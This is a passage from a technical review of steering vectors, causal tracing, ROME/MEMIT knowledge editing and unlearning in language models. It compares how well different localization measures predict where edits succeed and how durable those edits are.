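$$d' = \frac{|m_1-m_0|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_0^2)/2}}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the average positions of the two classes along δ, and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. On the tilted clouds, d′ is 1 along δ but 2.29 along the discriminant direction. The accuracy of the best probe can therefore be high even when the classes overlap along the vector that the researcher will actually add.

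Measuring directional agreement can reveal a problem that probe accuracy doesn't show. In the four clusters, a nonlinear probe detects the concept perfectly, but the two points without the concept need opposite changes to gain it, so the individual differences cancel.

Braun (2025) reports the same experiments at greater length in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and concludes that steering is unreliable because fixed vectors are too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. Low agreement fits this explanation, but it would also result from noisy activations or questions that have little in common. Testing the explanation would require checking whether a nonlinear edit succeeds on the data sets where δ fails, but Braun compares only fixed vectors.

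Separation along δ is close to the test that Galeone and colleagues propose. It now has support from 36 data sets, all in one model at one layer, but there are still exceptions in both directions. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, Gemma's δ for truthfulness barely separated the classes but steered well. In Galeone and colleagues' experiments, δ separated real from invented entities perfectly, but steering with it backfired.

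The choice of contrast may explain the second exception. Braun and colleagues compared two answers to the same question, so their δ reflected a difference in what the model does, whereas Galeone and colleagues compared two kinds of question, so theirs reflected a difference in what the model was asked. There is no particular reason to expect a vector from the second kind of contrast to change behaviour, however well it separates the classes. Nobody has tested this explanation by building both kinds of vector for the same set of behaviours.

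### The predictors compared

The table groups predictors by the choice they are meant to inform, because a measure that helps in choosing a concept may be useless for choosing a layer.

| Predictor | Choice | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Attention head | Better than random heads with δ, often no advantage with optimised edits (Wang and Veitch) | Finds where δ is easy to estimate |
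| Probe accuracy | Layer | Rank correlation of 0.004 in one setting and 0.64 in another (*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*) | Can be near its maximum at every layer |
| Logit-lens accuracy | Layer | Rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.92 within a concept (*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*) | Always using the second-to-last layer does almost as well |
| Logit-lens accuracy | Concept | Rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, or 0.50 to 0.93 for concepts above 0.1 (same study) | Misses early edits that start a computation |
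| Angle between detection and control | Concept | Similar in models that behave very differently (Galeone and colleagues) | Many different directions detect equally well |
| Directional agreement, or separation along δ | Concept | Both predict larger and more reliable effects in 36 data sets (Braun and colleagues) | One model and one layer, with exceptions elsewhere |
| Accuracy without steering | Task | Correlation of 0.73 to 0.87 (*Steerable but Not Decodable*) | Tested only for function vectors |
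| Share of the vector specific to the behaviour | Concept | 0.999 for refusal, which steered, and 0.119 for lapses, which did not (Liu) | Only two behaviours |
| Probe confidence | Individual input | Correlation of −0.002 (same study) | One kind of error |

The best predictors of where steering works are measured along the vector the researcher will add, or through the output the edit is supposed to change. The accuracy of a freely trained probe is measured without reference to either. It can still rule out sites where δ would be mostly noise, but a high score is not enough to determine where to edit.

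A researcher can also choose a layer by trying the edit at every layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* estimates that this takes about 30 times as much computation as the logit lens in a model with 32 layers. It is usually practical on a few dozen prompts, and it measures the effect of the edit directly. The researcher then needs separate prompts to measure how well the chosen layer works, because the best of 32 noisy results will look better than it is.

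## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

The best-known methods of knowledge editing locate a fact in the network and then change the weights there, for example to make the model state that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. They locate the fact with causal tracing, which changes the network's activations and measures the effect on the output. Because causal tracing intervenes on the network instead of training a probe, it doesn't risk detecting information that the network ignores. Even so, tracing a fact turned out to be almost useless for choosing which layer to edit for that fact. Other ways of locating facts, however, have sometimes made edits harder to undo.

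### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing together with an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Tracing compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the model usually loses the answer.
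3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one layer and one token.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much that activation matters.

The researchers traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. Restoring activations just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position.

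Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of only the feed-forward blocks or only the attention blocks. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

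### A detector joined to an addition

ROME edits the second weight matrix, W, of one feed-forward block. The first half of the block computes a vector k, called the key, at each token. W turns the key into a value, Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that stores a list of values V for a list of keys K with the smallest possible squared error, which means that

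$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps this error as small as possible while storing a new value v\* for the key k\* exactly:

$$\min_{\hat W}\;\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Solving this with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers gives

$$\hat W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Now subtract the first equation and write C for KKᵀ. The result is Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, and the condition Ŵk\* = v\* determines Λ. Multiplying Ŵ by any key k then shows what the edit does to any input:

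$$\hat W k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k)=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edited block adds a fixed vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by the score s(k), to its old output. The score is linear in the key and equals 1 at the edited key k\*. ROME's weight edit is therefore a linear detector joined to an additive edit, the same form as LEACE. Of all linear scores that equal 1 at k\*, this one has the smallest average square over the stored keys, so the edit changes the block's outputs for those keys as little as possible.

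The detector requires only one key and an estimate of C from Wikipedia text, not labelled classes. It is linear in the key, but the block computes the key as a nonlinear function of its input activation, so the edit is not affine in that activation.

ROME computes k\* by averaging the key at the last subject token across 50 prompts, each with a different random text before the subject. It finds v\* by gradient descent through the rest of the network to make "Paris" likely, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".

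The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 100% of edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was more likely than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

### How the detector causes failures

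An example with invented numbers shows how an edit can fail. Suppose the old answer leads the new one by 7 points in the model's token scores, adding the full vector moves the scores 10 points towards the new answer, and multiplying the vector by a score below 1 reduces this effect in proportion.

| Prompt | Detector score | Shift towards new answer | Final lead of new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 1 | 10 | 3 |
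| Paraphrase | 0.6 | 6 | −1 |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.02 | 0.2 | −6.8 |

The edit fails on the paraphrase, even though the detector would classify all three prompts correctly with a threshold of 0.5. This is because the edit depends on the size of the score, not just on whether it exceeds the threshold. Making the vector a third longer would make the edit work on the paraphrase, but it would also increase the effect on every unrelated prompt by a third.

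A single edit with a score of 0.02 does little harm, but the harm can build up. If 1,000 edits each add 0.02 of a vector, and the vectors have equal length, the total is about 0.63 of a full edit (0.02 × √1000) when the vectors are perpendicular to each other and 20 full edits when they all point the same way. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this kind of damage in GPT-J, where results on neighbouring facts kept declining as researchers made more edits one at a time.

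Other failures arise because the detector reads the key at the last subject token. GPT models process text from left to right, so this key cannot depend on the words that follow. The score therefore stays the same when the rest of the question is reworded, but also when it is replaced with a different question. The block adds the same vector whether the question is where the Space Needle is or who designed it, and only later layers can distinguish the two. This is why ROME needs its penalty on "The Space Needle is a".

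A prompt that never names the subject may not activate the detector. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" requires a second edit.

### Editing thousands of facts

A follow-up method, MEMIT, stores many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derive its change to the weights of one layer:

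$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, R contains the required change in value for each fact, and C₀ is a scaled covariance of the stored keys. For any input, the edit adds a weighted sum of the vectors in R, where each weight is a linear score of the input's key. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT fits it by least squares. With a single new fact, MEMIT's score at the edited key is a/(1 + a), where a = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*, so it is always below 1.

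MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that tracing identified. It first calculates the target activation at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on.

After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the intended answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After the same edits were made one at a time with ROME, it gave the intended answer to only 21.0%, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

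### Does tracing a fact predict where editing it works?

On average, ROME's edits succeeded most often near the middle layers where tracing had also shown large average effects, and its creators took this as support for their account of how models store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the relationship also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and many appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

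They then edited each fact at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

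In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success. Adding each fact's tracing effect at that layer raised this to 94.8%. The increase may be small partly because ROME succeeds almost everywhere, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain.

But Hase and colleagues also tested combinations of editing method and problem that left more variation. They applied four methods to each of five editing problems. The methods were ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of one layer or five with a cap on how far any weight could move. The table gives the variance that the choice of layer explained across the four methods, and the most that tracing added with any of them.

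| Problem | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer (%) | Most added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 68–95 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely | 7–75 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 64–93 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38–91 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely despite noise on the subject | 35–70 | 3.2 |

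Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share of variance explained. In tracing reversal with ROME, the choice of layer left 71% of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounted for only 1.5 percentage points of that. Tracing's small contribution overall therefore can't be explained by a lack of variance left to explain.

### Explanations that did not hold up

One possible explanation was that tracing and editing have different aims. Tracing restores a true answer from a noisy input, while most edits insert a false answer for a clean one. Fact forcing removes this difference, and with fine-tuning it showed the strongest relationship between tracing results and editing success. Comparing the five editing problems suggests that the noisy input was responsible, since changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, had little effect. However,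 the relationship was only slightly stronger, and fact forcing has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues also tested several other explanations:

- Tracing restored five layers at a time, while ROME edits only one. But edits to five layers were no more closely related to tracing.
- Facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them. But for the 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers, tracing still added only 0.2 points for ROME.
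- Restoring activations might be a poor way to locate facts. But setting activations to zero and measuring the damage did not predict success either.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second data set of questions, and other measures of success, including performance on paraphrases and similar subjects.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that another layer supplies. Suppose layer 17 adds 7 points to the score for Seattle. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 points to the score for Paris will succeed, even though tracing correctly identifies layer 17 as the source of Seattle. ROME's gradient search makes this easier because it adjusts the new value to account for what the later layers do. Optimised edits to attention heads also succeeded when the heads were chosen at random.

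One difficulty with this hypothesis is that it should matter where information enters the residual stream, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. Hase and colleagues left this question open.

The regression by Hase and colleagues tests whether tracing a particular fact helps in choosing which layer to edit for that fact. It does not test whether tracing averaged over many facts gives a good default layer for the whole model, because it attributes any effect that depends only on the layer to the layer rather than to tracing. Averaged tracing could still be useful, and Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the last subject token.

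### One layer for the whole model

Later methods mostly use tracing in this averaged form. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) ran MEMIT on its original layers in GPT-J and took layers 5 to 10 for LLaMA from earlier research. Averaged tracing is also common in unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Both *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026) choose layers by tracing 1,000 general facts instead of the knowledge being removed. *KUDA* does this once per model because repeating it for every data set would take too much computation.

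Choosing a layer separately for each fact would bring little benefit. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer in three models and five data sets, then compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that worked best on average. In LLaMA2-7B, average success on one set of questions was 0.969 at each fact's best layer and 0.967 at the fixed layer. The gap was larger for biographies in GPT-2 XL (0.890 compared with 0.826), but the layer chosen by averaged tracing reached only 0.689 in that test. The best fixed layer differed between models but varied little between data sets.

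Datta and colleagues also propose a way to find a good fixed layer without making any edits. For each layer L, they compute the gradients of the loss for the old answer and the new answer with respect to that layer's weights θ_L, and add up their dot products over a sample of facts:

$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old}_i)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new}_i)$$

One way to choose which layer to edit is to pick the one with the highest total gradient score. In GPT-2 XL, this layer gave better overall results than the one chosen by tracing in 11 of 12 combinations of editing method and data set in the main comparison, though the average improvement was only about 2%. On one data set, tested in three models, it beat randomly chosen layers by an average of 8.7%. Tracing also did better than random choice. The gradient score may be a slightly better guide because, unlike tracing,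 it takes the new answer into account.

Two studies that chose individual weights or neurons to edit differ on how much precise location helps. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) chose weights by their gradients. Using about a quarter of the facts to choose the weights worked about as well as using all the facts, and disturbed unrelated knowledge less. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing individually chosen neurons was more successful and more selective than editing with methods based on causal tracing. That comparison is between complete editing methods, so the choice of location may not explain the whole difference.

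Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the usual editing location also works in models that fill in masked words in any order. Tracing located facts in the same place as in ordinary language models, the early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the last subject token. Edits also worked best in this general region, but the best layers did not exactly match the traced ones, so the researchers chose layers by trying edits directly.

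Even at a good location, the edit worked less well for answers longer than one token. These models generate long answers through intermediate stages where some tokens are visible and others still masked, but the edit had been optimised only for fully masked answers. Optimising it for the intermediate stages too restored much of the lost performance without changing the location.

### When location makes an edit harder to undo

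If an edit only overrides a fact, the old answer may still be present and recoverable. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested whether an edit's location affects how well it lasts. It compared editing components chosen by causal tracing with editing the feed-forward blocks that first look up a fact about a subject.

For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found these lookup blocks with linear probes, choosing the layers where probe accuracy rose rapidly, not where it was highest. For example, if accuracy at successive layers were 35%, 40%, 80%, 95% and 96%, the lookup would be at the third and fourth layers. The fifth layer has the highest accuracy mostly because the residual stream carries the information forward.

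CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so the researchers first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the feed-forward blocks that supply those components with information.

They fine-tuned the same number of weights in each case, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they assigned new sports to 16 or 64 athletes, only edits to the lookup blocks carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Causal tracing and related methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

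The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. After the edits chosen by tracing, probes on the early layers also identified the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. This is partly unavoidable, because an edit can't change activations in the layers before it.

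The evidence on relearning comes from this one task. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup blocks carried over better to paraphrases and multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered little no matter where the edit was made. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, or of every athlete in another sport, most edit locations worked about equally well.

The findings of Guo and colleagues are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, although Guo and colleagues present theirs as a reply. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit produces a new answer, which it can do by overriding the old one. Guo and colleagues also measured whether the old answer can return. They show that a probe can help researchers choose where to edit if they look for where information appears, not just where it is easiest to read.

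*Where Identity Lives* (2026) similarly distinguishes layers that take part in recalling a fact from layers where an edit can remove it. It selects layers in models that process images and text by combining causal tracing with tests that transplant weights and measure interference. The selected layers were important for removing knowledge of particular people without examples of what the model should keep.

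### Models with a known storage location

Researchers normally don't know where a model stores a fact, so they can only compare one localization method with another. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and choosing where they would store facts. They trained the models on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

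AUROC measured how precisely each method targeted the right weights. Here it is the chance that a method changes a randomly chosen weight that stores the unwanted details more than a randomly chosen weight that doesn't. In the smaller model, with email addresses as the target, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights, which scored 0.915. Suppressing the addresses therefore didn't require finding the weights that stored them.

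The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on other personal details and asked for the removed addresses 200 times. The models revealed the fewest addresses when unlearning had targeted the correct weights. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method was just as resistant to this recovery. The methods also differed in their unlearning objectives, so location may not explain all of the advantage.

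These models are also a poor test of choosing layers, because the storage weights were scattered at random over nearly the whole network and no layer contained an unusually large share of them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such well-defined places. They also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which reported that success in unlearning does not depend causally on editing the weights that localization methods select.

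Location may matter less than how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the knowledge to be kept. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied the same three unlearning algorithms, with the same data, to different models. With each algorithm, models that represented the two kinds of knowledge more separately lost less of what they were meant to keep. One possible reason comes from ROME's formula. If two facts have very similar keys, a linear detector that responds strongly to one will also respond to the other. Editing a different layer helps only if the keys are further apart there.
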